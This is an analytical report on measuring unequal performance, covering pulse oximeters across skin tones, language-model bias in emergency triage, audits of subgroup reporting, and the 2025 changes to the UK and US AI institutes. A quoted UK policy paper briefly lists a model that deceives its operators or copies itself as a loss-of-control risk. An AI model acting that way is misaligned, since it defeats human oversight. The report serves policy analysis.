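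At the same arterial saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical dark-skinned patient than for a typical light-skinned one, depending on the model. When arterial saturation was 92% or less, the device showed more than 94% between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time for dark skin and between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for light skin. False alarms were less common in patients with dark skin, because the upward shift that hides low oxygen also prevents some unnecessary alarms. Root-mean-square error (A_rms) showed no clear pattern by skin tone, because random error dominated it.

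The patients were on ventilators, and poor circulation may have made the gaps larger than they would be at home. Only 16% of the arterial values were 92% or lower. Hospital studies generally include few very low values because staff treat low oxygen as soon as they find it.

*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, reports that nine of 18 prospective clinical studies found no effect of skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants but only one in its dark-skinned group, so it could hardly have detected a difference. The FDA has partnered with Stanford University on a study of children and intends to update its recommendations for some young patients as results become available.

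### The 2025 draft criteria

The FDA's advisers concluded in November 2022 that oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin and that this put those patients at greater risk. A second panel generally supported the agency's proposed approach in February 2024. The resulting draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of measurements.

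The FDA would have manufacturers classify volunteers by comparing their foreheads with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colours. The lightest group covers tones 1 to 4, the middle group 5 to 7 and the darkest 8 to 10. Each group should include at least a quarter of the volunteers. Because people can disagree about a colour match, manufacturers should also use an instrument to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), which falls as skin gets darker. At least half of the darkest group should have an ITA of −50° or lower.

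| What the manufacturer measures | Arterial saturation 70–85% | Arterial saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Arms across all volunteers and saturations | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Largest difference in mean error between any two skin-tone groups | Below 3.5 points | Below 1.5 points |
| Difference in mean error across 100° of ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin | Below 3.5 points | Below 1.5 points |

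The FDA calls the second and third criteria "non-disparate performance". A device should meet all three, so a good average no longer makes up for a large gap.

Suppose a manufacturer tests an oximeter on three groups of equal size, and each group's mean error is the same at every saturation. The random spread is 1.8 points in each group. The last column gives the chance that a person whose true saturation is 92% gets a reading above 94%, assuming normally distributed errors.

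| Skin-tone group | Mean error | Chance of a reading above 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Light | +0.5 points | 20% |
| Medium | +1.0 points | 29% |
| Dark | +2.2 points | 54% |

The overall error is

Arms = √[(0.5² + 1.0² + 2.2²) ÷ 3 + 1.8²] = √(2.03 + 3.24) ≈ 2.3%.

That is below the 3% limit. The largest gap is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 points, which is acceptable at low saturations but too large above 85%, so the device fails. Subtracting a point from every reading would not fix this, since it would shift all three groups equally and leave the gap at 1.7.

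However, it could close the gap by making the device less accurate on light skin. If the light group's mean error rose to 0.8 points, the gap would fall to 1.4 and Arms would still be about 2.3%. This is levelling down, and the limit on Arms does little to prevent it.

### Confidence limits and sample size

A measured gap of 1.4 points would probably still fail, because the FDA recommends that manufacturers show each result with statistical confidence. In practice, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval has to be below the limit. Suppose individuals' average errors vary around their group's mean with a standard deviation of 1.25 points. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.5 points, so the measured gap would have to be below 1.0. With eight people in each group, the margin is about 1.2 points, so it would have to be below 0.3.

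This probably helps explain the results when researchers tested 34 oximeters against the criteria they expected from the FDA and from ISO, the international standards body. With groups of 24 people, 22 devices met the FDA's 2013 limit on Arms and 21 met the expected ISO criteria, which also limit the gap, but only one met the expected FDA criteria. More devices passed with larger groups, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included. A good device can therefore fail a small study, and a bad one can pass by luck if the manufacturer only has to report the measured gap.

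### Objections from both sides

Device makers objected most to the draft's figure of 150 participants. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders* that the trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA called it arbitrary and preferred the 24 participants planned for the revised ISO standard. They warned that testing laboratories lacked the capacity for such large studies, which could lead to shortages, especially of devices for newborns. MDMA wanted the FDA to withdraw the draft.

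Lipnick and colleagues, whose university laboratory tests oximeters, share part of this concern. They think that only one or two manufacturers could complete such studies soon, and that higher prices or less choice could harm patients. They suggest an adaptive design, which starts with fewer volunteers and adds more if the results are unclear. The draft already allows this, but they want the FDA to specify a minimum number of volunteers. An adaptive design seems the better way to limit costs, because only devices with unclear results would need a large study.

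Other critics consider the criteria too weak. Martin and colleagues point out that a 1.5-point difference across 100° of ITA would count as non-disparate, although differences of about that size or smaller produced large gaps in missed cases in their study. The worked example supports them. If the dark group's mean error were 1.9 points, the gap would be 1.4 points, within the limit, but the chance of a falsely reassuring reading would be 48% for dark skin and 20% for light skin. A limit on missed cases would be closer to what matters to patients, but it would require many measurements near the cut-off, and hospitals use different cut-offs.

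Lipnick and colleagues also point out that the recruitment rules allow as few as 12.5% of the volunteers to have dark skin as measured by the instrument, because the darkest group can be a quarter of the total and only half of that group has to measure as dark. They add that the FDA derived its limits on the gap largely from preliminary data on one or two oximeters. The draft relies on healthy volunteers and does not ban warming their hands, so a device could pass and still perform unequally in intensive care. McCarty (2025) reports in *ISO, IEC advise against simplistic approaches to pulse ox performance* that the international standards bodies made a related point about the strength of the pulse in the tissue.

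The American Medical Association wanted labels to state plainly when a device is known to be inaccurate for some patients. The FDA's draft recommends a favourable statement for devices that show non-disparate performance, and a general warning that skin pigmentation may affect readings. A buyer might not learn from the general warning that a particular model had performed badly. Abrams, who commented for the consumer group Public Citizen, proposed that each label give the average difference in accuracy between very light and very dark skin. He also urged the FDA to recall the worst devices. He found that price was not strongly related to accuracy among 33 models costing $10 to $5,999.

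### A pass mark that does not yet bind anyone

If the FDA finalised the draft, the guidance would still be non-binding, but non-disparate performance across skin tones would come close to a pass-or-fail test for new oximeters. A manufacturer seeking 510(k) clearance would also compare its device's performance across skin tones with the predicate's, which could prevent a new product from repeating an older device's gap unnoticed.

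Devices already on sale would not have to leave the market. Their makers could submit new performance data, which the FDA intends to review within 30 days, and the agency proposes to publish a list of the devices it has reviewed, according to the magazine Undark. The draft does not cover most oximeters sold in shops and online, because companies sell them for general wellness, sport or aviation. People still use them to decide whether to see a doctor. AdvaMed argued that strict tests could push more manufacturers towards this unregulated market.

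The draft has moved slowly since publication. For fiscal 2026 the FDA put its oximeter guidance on a list called "Under Construction", below both priority lists, and changed the title from one about premarket submissions to "Assessing Clinical and Scientific Evidence". The FDA gave no reason on the list. The guidance is back on the second-tier priority list for fiscal 2027, which is some progress.

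In February 2024 Masimo's MightySat Medical became the first medical fingertip oximeter that the FDA cleared for sale without a prescription, and Nonin's TruO2 followed late that year. Undark reports that Nonin's own data show reliable readings across skin tones. Claims like this may help a company win customers even without a binding rule, but buyers can't easily compare them until companies use the same test.

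The FDA's definition of safety permitted a limit on the gap, but outside pressure probably did more to produce one. The wording that lets the agency consider subgroups existed long before 2020, as did evidence of the problem. Then the pandemic made oximeters far more important, a prominent journal published a simple comparison, and 25 state attorneys general pressed the agency to act, while others sued manufacturers.

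### Medical advice that changes with the patient's identity

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured a different kind of gap in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version did not describe the patient's identity, and the others added labels such as Black, homeless, high-income or transgender. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, which the researchers compared with the answers for the unlabelled version and with doctors' judgments.

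The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the doctors considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income.

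In one respect this is stronger evidence than any hospital comparison of oximeters. Only the label changed, so illness and base rates can't explain the difference. But an oximeter reading can be checked against an arterial blood test, and no equivalent test exists for how urgently a patient needs a scan. More urgent care for Black patients could mean unnecessary procedures for some and an earlier diagnosis for others. The experiment also didn't follow real patients or test whether doctors would have accepted the advice.

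Newer models may behave differently, and the same model may behave differently when its instructions change, as in the radiology experiment with three 2025 models. A test like Omar's is therefore most useful when repeated for each model and each intended use. Repeating it is much cheaper than recruiting 150 volunteers.

No American regulator is clearly required to act on such a result. The FDA regulates products intended for diagnosis or treatment, so device law would usually not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose developer does not offer it for those purposes, much as it does not cover a "wellness" oximeter. If a company sold the same model as a triage tool, the FDA could demand results by group and refuse to authorise it. Taylor reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting advice on generative AI, so its expectations may become clearer.

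If hospital staff entered a patient's race or sex into the model, section 92.210 of the civil-rights regulations would require the hospital, but not the developer, to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Income and homelessness are not protected characteristics under section 1557, so the rule would not cover the difference in scans unless the difference also correlated with race or another protected trait.

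Someone who asked a chatbot for advice at home would have less protection. The developer's frontier safety framework and the state laws on catastrophic risk would probably not cover the difference. European authorities have clearer grounds to act on some uses, because the EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. The AI Office could also act on the underlying model if it judged the bias to be a systemic risk. In either case, the authorities would have to decide without anything like the FDA's 1.5-point limit.

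## Audits of what gets tested

A regulator or a company can act on a gap between groups only after someone has measured it. Several research teams have counted how often device manufacturers, AI developers and academics measure these gaps. Most of these audits count published results, because the tests themselves are often confidential. For oximeters, FDA staff have also examined some of the confidential files.

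### Oximeter files before and after 2013

In an audit published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2024, Kadija Ferryman, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues studied what happened after the FDA recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin colours. They searched 767 clearance summaries, the public documents that describe a cleared device and its testing, for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The trade magazine Sleep Review gives the counts.

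| Period | Summaries | With at least one term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 | 4.1% |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 | 13.8% |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 | 25% |

The share rose sixfold, but three-quarters of the recent summaries still contained none of the terms. Those that used the terms often described volunteers only as "dark" or "light", or by ethnic or racial background. Ferryman concluded that the results showed the limits of relying on voluntary guidance alone.

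FDA staff found far more information in the full submissions, which the public can't see. Their *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022) examined 44 submissions for prescription oximeters, half from before the 2013 guidance and half from after it.

| In the full submission | Before (22 files) | After (22 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of skin pigmentation | 11 | 21 |
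| Volunteers' race or ethnicity | 15 | 17 |
| Volunteers' age | 20 | 18 |
| Data for each volunteer | 12 | 21 |
| Plots of the errors at different oxygen levels | 8 | 22 |
| Label warns that dark skin may affect accuracy | 2 | 6 |
| Median number of volunteers | 12 | 12 |

Before 2013, about two-thirds of the sampled submissions gave the volunteers' race or ethnicity, but only 4.1% of public summaries mentioned either. A summary that doesn't mention race is therefore weak evidence that the manufacturer tested only white volunteers.

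The two counts also differ in which files they include. FDA staff left out submissions that needed no clinical data, such as those for minor changes to an existing device. They excluded 22 of the 50 submissions they sampled from after the guidance and 10 of the 34 from before it. Ferryman's team counted all the summaries they found. If the same proportions applied to those summaries, about 150 of the 268 recent ones would have needed clinical data, and the 67 that mention race or skin colour would be 45% of them. The same adjustment gives about 6% for the period before 2013. This rough calculation suggests that the JAMA audit understates both the recent level and the increase.

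### What the recommendation changed

The guidance probably changed what manufacturers sent to the FDA. Pigmentation categories, data for each volunteer and error plots, all of which the guidance had asked for, became much more common. Reporting of volunteers' age and race hardly changed, as one would expect if the guidance, rather than a general trend towards fuller paperwork, caused the increase. But the samples are small, and because the guidance applied to every manufacturer, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

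The tests themselves changed much less. The median study still had 12 volunteers, of whom only two needed to have dark skin, and manufacturers still pooled everyone's results. The FDA had based the recommended share of dark-skinned volunteers on census figures for race, not on how skin tones vary in the population. Its review counts how many submissions described volunteers' skin colour, but not how many reported accuracy separately for each skin colour.

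The pass criterion matters more than the recruitment advice. Of the 34 oximeters tested with groups of 24 people in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, 28 met the 2017 international standard, 22 met the FDA's 2013 limit, and only one met the criteria expected from the new draft. Martin and colleagues point out that the international standard has no requirements on skin tone.

### AI-enabled devices

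Public summaries for AI-enabled devices have also become more informative, though they started from a very low level. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 devices of this kind the FDA authorised in 2024. Sex data appeared in 73 summaries (43.5%), and race or ethnicity data in 26 (15.5%). An earlier review of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023 found race or ethnicity data in only 3.6%.

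These figures describe who took part in a test, not how well the device worked for them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no bias assessment for 91.3% of devices. The few it found dealt mainly with sex and age.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is the newest audit and covers summaries from 2021 to 2025. The researchers looked for evidence on six aspects of trustworthy AI. For fairness, they accepted a subgroup analysis, a comparison of performance across populations, or steps to reduce bias. The share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

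That increase is encouraging, but the percentages leave out many devices. Salih and colleagues screened 1,105 summaries and dropped 586 in which they found nothing relevant to any of the six aspects. Over the whole period, 130 summaries had evidence on fairness, which is 25% of the 519 they kept but only 12% of all 1,105. Results for clinical groups also counted as evidence on fairness, so a summary could be included in the 130 without giving results by race or sex.

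Other reporting did not improve in the same way. The share of summaries with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%, and the share covering at least three of the six aspects showed no clear trend. The rise in fairness evidence therefore probably reflects growing attention to bias rather than greater openness in general. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices can't explain all of the rise, which began before the draft appeared in January 2025. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts had called for representative data in their principles for machine learning in medical devices, and researchers were publicising biased medical software throughout the period.

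*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) warns against drawing conclusions about the FDA's reviews from these documents. What a manufacturer submits, what reviewers evaluate and what the public can read are three different things. The oximeter files support this warning. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI devices, so it is unclear how many subgroup tests remain in confidential files. But unpublished tests are of little use to a hospital choosing a product.

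Such results could also appear in published studies. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that only 77 of 545 radiology studies reported both patient numbers and performance for a demographic group, and just eight did so for race or ethnicity. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group. Studies funded by the manufacturer were about as likely to do so as others. This does not support the idea that sponsors are suppressing bad results, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

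Combining the existing studies would not fill the gap, because many are too small. Of 21 datasets used to test software that detects tuberculosis, 14 may have had too few patients to compare men and women. The reviewers estimate that if 10% of the people tested have the disease, a study needs about 1,400 people of each sex to include about 140 sick men and 140 sick women.

The problem extends beyond the FDA. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved Japanese products it examined reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) did report results by scanner brand, so their makers evidently could publish some subgroup results. One system for finding lung nodules, for example, detected 65% of them on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment.

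Some results by group are missing because clinical evidence of any kind is scarce, and a company that has run no clinical study has no results to break down by race. Only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity, the basic measures of how well a test identifies sick and healthy people. The title of a review of devices authorised up to December 2025 sums up the evidence on whether they help patients: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

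### What frontier developers report

Reuel and colleagues did a similar audit of general-purpose AI models. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, nearly all of which outsiders produced or helped produce. They scored how much detail these gave on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance, privacy and environmental costs. A report received 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly.

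Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of this difference arises because the researchers searched for outside evaluations of these particular subjects, and the papers they kept were all peer-reviewed. A developer's report covers everything about a new model and scores 0 on any subject it leaves out. The comparison still shows that anyone who wants details about bias usually has to look beyond the developer's documents. But outsiders mostly study popular models, so a less-used model may have no detailed evaluation from anyone.

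Developers' reporting on bias has also become less detailed over time. The yearly figures below are averages of the audit's quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models released.

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January–September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and demeaning content | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
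| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Reuel and colleagues also found the decline within individual companies, though a change in which companies were releasing models could account for some of it. Meta reported bias tests in some detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reports from Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

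Scores for bias partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, from 0.32 to 1.09. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a single detailed report could raise the average by 0.27. The European Code of Practice, published that quarter, may have encouraged companies to report more, but one quarter is too little evidence to tell.

### The reasons that staff give

In September 2025, the researchers also interviewed ten people who had worked on model development, evaluation or governance at companies and non-profits. One company employee said bias received reasonable consideration but was "not a priority right now", and that staff played it down because of the political climate. The same person said social impact evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product or affect business results, or "if regulation forces us".

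Another interviewee said that businesses worry about toxic output because they already manage it as a corporate risk, but see less danger to their reputation in bias or unequal performance. Several people said that good tests don't exist for many social harms, that designing new ones takes a lot of time, and that some organisations lack the staff.

The ten interviews help explain the scores, but they are too few to establish how common each reason is, and the sample included few people from outside Europe and North America. Environmental reporting fell furthest even though companies had already shown they could do it, so a lack of methods can't explain that decline. One interviewee said that firms avoid the subject because they don't want to look bad. A lack of methods better explains the scores for bias, which depends heavily on how people use a model.

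### What safety researchers study

Academic research provides many of the tests that companies and regulators later use. Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. They used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning.

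The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers grew more slowly and made up 6.0% of the total in 2025. Eleven percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

The contrast between 11% and 78% follows largely from the definitions. The instructions defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They also classified work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models. A paper testing whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to Black users would therefore normally count as ethics, so it would raise the ethics percentage but not the safety one.

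Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem. They chose the narrow definition because it determines which risks companies act on under their safety frameworks, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are partial exceptions. They added three other measures to avoid relying on that definition.

| Measure | Result | How far it avoids the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers that mention race | 8 of 2,182 | Only partly, since most papers about racial bias had already gone to ethics |
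| Abstracts focused on race that describe the harm in safety terms | 3 of 254 | Mostly, since the model recorded vocabulary separately from the paper's class |
| Papers focused on race at the three ethics conferences | 139 of 254 | Mostly, since it depends on where the paper appeared |

The figures on vocabulary and conferences are therefore the most informative. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those focused on race. The four machine learning conferences published 76% of all the papers but 12% of those focused on race. This is good evidence that researchers treat racial harm as a separate subject from safety. The reason is unclear, because researchers also choose conferences where reviewers know their subject and use the words those reviewers expect.

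The audit used a language model to check for mentions of race, but only in the titles and abstracts of papers the model had already classed as safety or ethics. When a second model repeated the work on samples, its labels matched the first model's well on whether an abstract mentioned social harm. They matched less well on whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper for the paper to count, so the totals for each field are less certain than the findings on race.

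Silva and Oduro's figures also bear on the complaint that safety research crowds out research on present harms. As safety research grew, ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all papers. These counts cannot show whether ethics research on race would have grown faster without the competition.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in the audit dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Far more studied how models work internally, how to provoke bad behaviour, or how to train models to behave acceptably. The figure of 28 understates the work on extreme risks, because the audit gave each paper only one main topic and left out preprints, workshop papers and industry reports. Even so, most safety papers at these conferences addressed neither catastrophes nor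 unequal harm. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements and 1% used data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers that used such data.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the division between the fields by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences, then linked authors who had published together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, significantly more than in networks with randomly shuffled labels or links.

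Safety and ethics researchers are less separate than this suggests. Among authors in the network, all of whom had at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few well-connected people connect the fields, since the top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore arises because academic networks form around prolific authors, and the division between safety and ethics adds only a little.

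Roytburg and Miller found roughly equal numbers of papers in the two fields, with 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 mixed. Silva and Oduro counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same years. The two studies did not cover exactly the same conferences, but a major reason for the difference is that Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety. Claims about which field is larger depend heavily on such choices.

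Co-authorship can affect testing indirectly, because a team without anyone who studies discrimination may not think to compare results by group, or know how to do it well. But people also choose co-authors who share their training, employer or friends, so the fields could be divided even if everyone defined safety the same way.

### Whether a definition changed the testing

None of these audits was designed to isolate the effect of a definition. They compare different things, so some provide more evidence about causes than others.

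| Evidence | Comparison | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Full oximeter submissions | Before and after a dated recommendation | Other changes in the industry around 2013 |
| Public device summaries | Different years | Tests that manufacturers ran but did not publish |
| Developers' reports | Different years and companies | Politics, reputation, cost and a lack of good tests |
| Conference papers | Two fields, sorted by definition | The sorting rules and the conferences' own subjects |
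| Co-authorship | Links within and between fields | Training, employers and personal contacts |

The oximeter submissions are the best evidence that an institution's words changed what companies did. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers submit certain evidence, and they largely did, although the agency had not changed its definition of safety. This suggests that regulators can get more testing by asking for it specifically, whether or not they redefine safety. They also tend to get only what they ask for. For example, a typical study included just two dark-skinned volunteers.

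For frontier models, one can at least compare companies that define safety differently. Cohere, whose framework covers discrimination, averaged 1.83 for detail on bias and 2.0 for unequal performance, compared with 1.47 and 1.18 for OpenAI, whose framework omits it. This fits the claim that a broader definition leads to more testing, but Google scored 2.0 on bias and its framework also omits discrimination. Cohere published its framework only in 2025, so it may have written down a concern it already had. Its business customers also have their own reasons to want such tests.

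The trends over time don't clearly support the claim either. If companies had cut back on whatever their frameworks left out, the scores for bias and unequal performance should both have fallen much more than the score for sensitive content, which firms already treat as a corporate risk. From 2022 to 2025, the bias score fell by 39%, but the other two each fell by about 28%. The interviews suggest that commercial value, regulation and politics are more immediate influences. A company's definition of safety could still determine which tests staff must run when those influences weaken.

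The evidence that companies' frameworks influence what gets tested is weakest for academic research. The frameworks concentrate on a few extreme dangers, but researchers at the leading conferences rarely made those dangers their main subject. Grants and cheap automated benchmarks may influence researchers' choices more than the frameworks do.

A better test would be to study companies that change their definitions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, while Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation. Researchers could compare how thoroughly each company tested for persuasion before and after it changed its policy, but they would need access to unpublished tests to be sure the testing had changed and not just the reporting.

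## Funding records: what gets paid for

The British and American governments both rewrote the remits of their AI safety institutes in 2025. The remits influence which tests public money pays for, although neither institute decides whether a company may release a model. Both governments published their aims, so readers can compare each government's aims before and after the change. Budgets and grant records give some idea of whether spending changed accordingly.

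### The British institute

The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models before and after release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control. A policy paper presented to Parliament that month, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for early evaluations:

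- **Dual-use capabilities**, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science
- **Societal impacts**, including privacy harms, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination
- **System safety and security**, meaning how well a model's safeguards resist attack
- **Loss of control**, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The British government therefore counted bias as a safety matter at the start. In the paper, it proposed studying societal impacts partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people use the models. The institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias. The government did not commit to these plans. It wrote that evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas and gave the research projects only as possible examples.

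On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would prioritise serious risks with security implications, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

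Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", according to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, but it may describe what the staff actually did. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the institute since its launch, also said that it had focused on security from the start. If they are right, the government changed the definition to fit the work, and the new wording redirected little money. Staffing figures for the societal impacts work in 2024 and 2026 would help show whether that happened.

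In the same statement, Kyle said the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". An institute can test for bias without making that decision. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the British police's face recognition software, it counted false positives for each group and left the Home Office to choose a response. The AI Security Institute could test language models the same way and leave the legal judgment to courts and regulators.

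The new remit covers fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as well as catastrophes. Neither fraud nor the images would meet the threshold of thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework, and the images by definition harm one group, children. The British government will thus pay for research on an unequally distributed harm if a criminal causes it. An employer's biased hiring tool would usually fall outside the institute's focus, because no criminal or hostile state is involved.

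The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording is broad enough to cover bias, which the government excluded in a separate announcement. Anyone who relies on mission statements to judge what an institute funds could therefore miss such an exclusion.

### The case for specialisation

Kyle also gave the best defence of the change in his statement, which is that others are responsible for this work. His department was supporting work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme to develop technical and social remedies for discrimination, and promoting responsible use through its work on AI assurance.

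Specialisation makes sense for an institute with limited staff. The 2023 policy paper argued that only governments can evaluate some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge, and said that the institute would concentrate on research that others could not do or were not doing. A university team doesn't need a security clearance to test a chatbot for bias with thousands of pairs of job applications, but it can't easily find out how much the chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent. Outside researchers already publish more detailed tests for bias than developers do.

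This defence works only if the other teams have enough money and access. The AI Security Institute can examine some models before release, whereas outside researchers usually have to wait. By the time a separate fairness team discovered that a model marked down women's applications, employers might already be using it. The institute could solve this by sharing its access or running the fairness team's tests itself. In his statement, Kyle did not mention such an arrangement or give a budget for the Challenge. Paying companies to develop remedies is also a different task from checking each new model.

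Critics doubted that the change only reassigned responsibilities. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported complaints that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". One critic was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. According to the 2023 paper, the evaluations of societal impacts would build on the institute's work. His reaction suggests that at least one likely partner did not see the new arrangement as a handover.

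### The American institute

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST changed its instructions to the institute's outside scientists before the government changed the institute's name. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes the changes, citing a report in Wired. In the earlier research agreement, NIST had encouraged these scientists to identify bias and discrimination in models' outputs. In the new instructions, it asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to have.

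NIST dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness", which suggests that the new administration objected to a wider set of ideas than fairness alone. If a narrow definition of safety had simply crowded out fairness, NIST would have kept "AI safety".

On 3 June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would evaluate AI capabilities that might endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems for back doors and covert influence, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The statement did not mention discrimination or name another office that would test for it.

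The restriction to national security mostly excludes bias, though the word "demonstrable" alone would not, since testers can measure bias. CAISI might still study a model that gave poor advice to soldiers from one ethnic group, but it would have little reason to study the same bias in a bank's lending tool.

This also makes the American division of labour harder to defend than the British one. Other federal bodies cover some discrimination, including the FDA for medical devices and HHS for hospitals. But neither has a general duty to test frontier models, and the Commerce Department did not present their work as replacing what NIST's partners had been doing.

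### NIST's consortium and risk framework

NIST had also brought together more than 280 organisations in an AI Safety Institute Consortium to develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American technology. The news site FedScoop described this as part of a "trend away from safety", but NIST said some of the earlier work would continue, and it restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

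One of the six new task groups has "Bias Effects" in its name. NIST will run it with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, so that analysts can use language models with confidence. The task group's listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack. An error that affects one ethnic group more than others could count as flawed reasoning, but the description includes no request for results by group. Another task group, which is developing tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, may offer more room for such work.

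The consortium's entry rules are much broader than its agenda. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* invite any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, including foreign ones, and set no deadline for applications. A university laboratory that studies fairness could therefore join, but an individual researcher could not. Members sign a cooperative research agreement. Federal law allows NIST to contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but not to pay its partners, so a member would need other funding for a study of bias.

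NIST also restricts what members can say publicly about the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements and use an approved paragraph that describes the consortium's purpose as promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Readers will therefore learn little from members' press releases about whether anyone in the consortium is measuring discrimination.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, is also being revised. The 2023 edition treats managing harmful bias as part of making AI trustworthy. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page.

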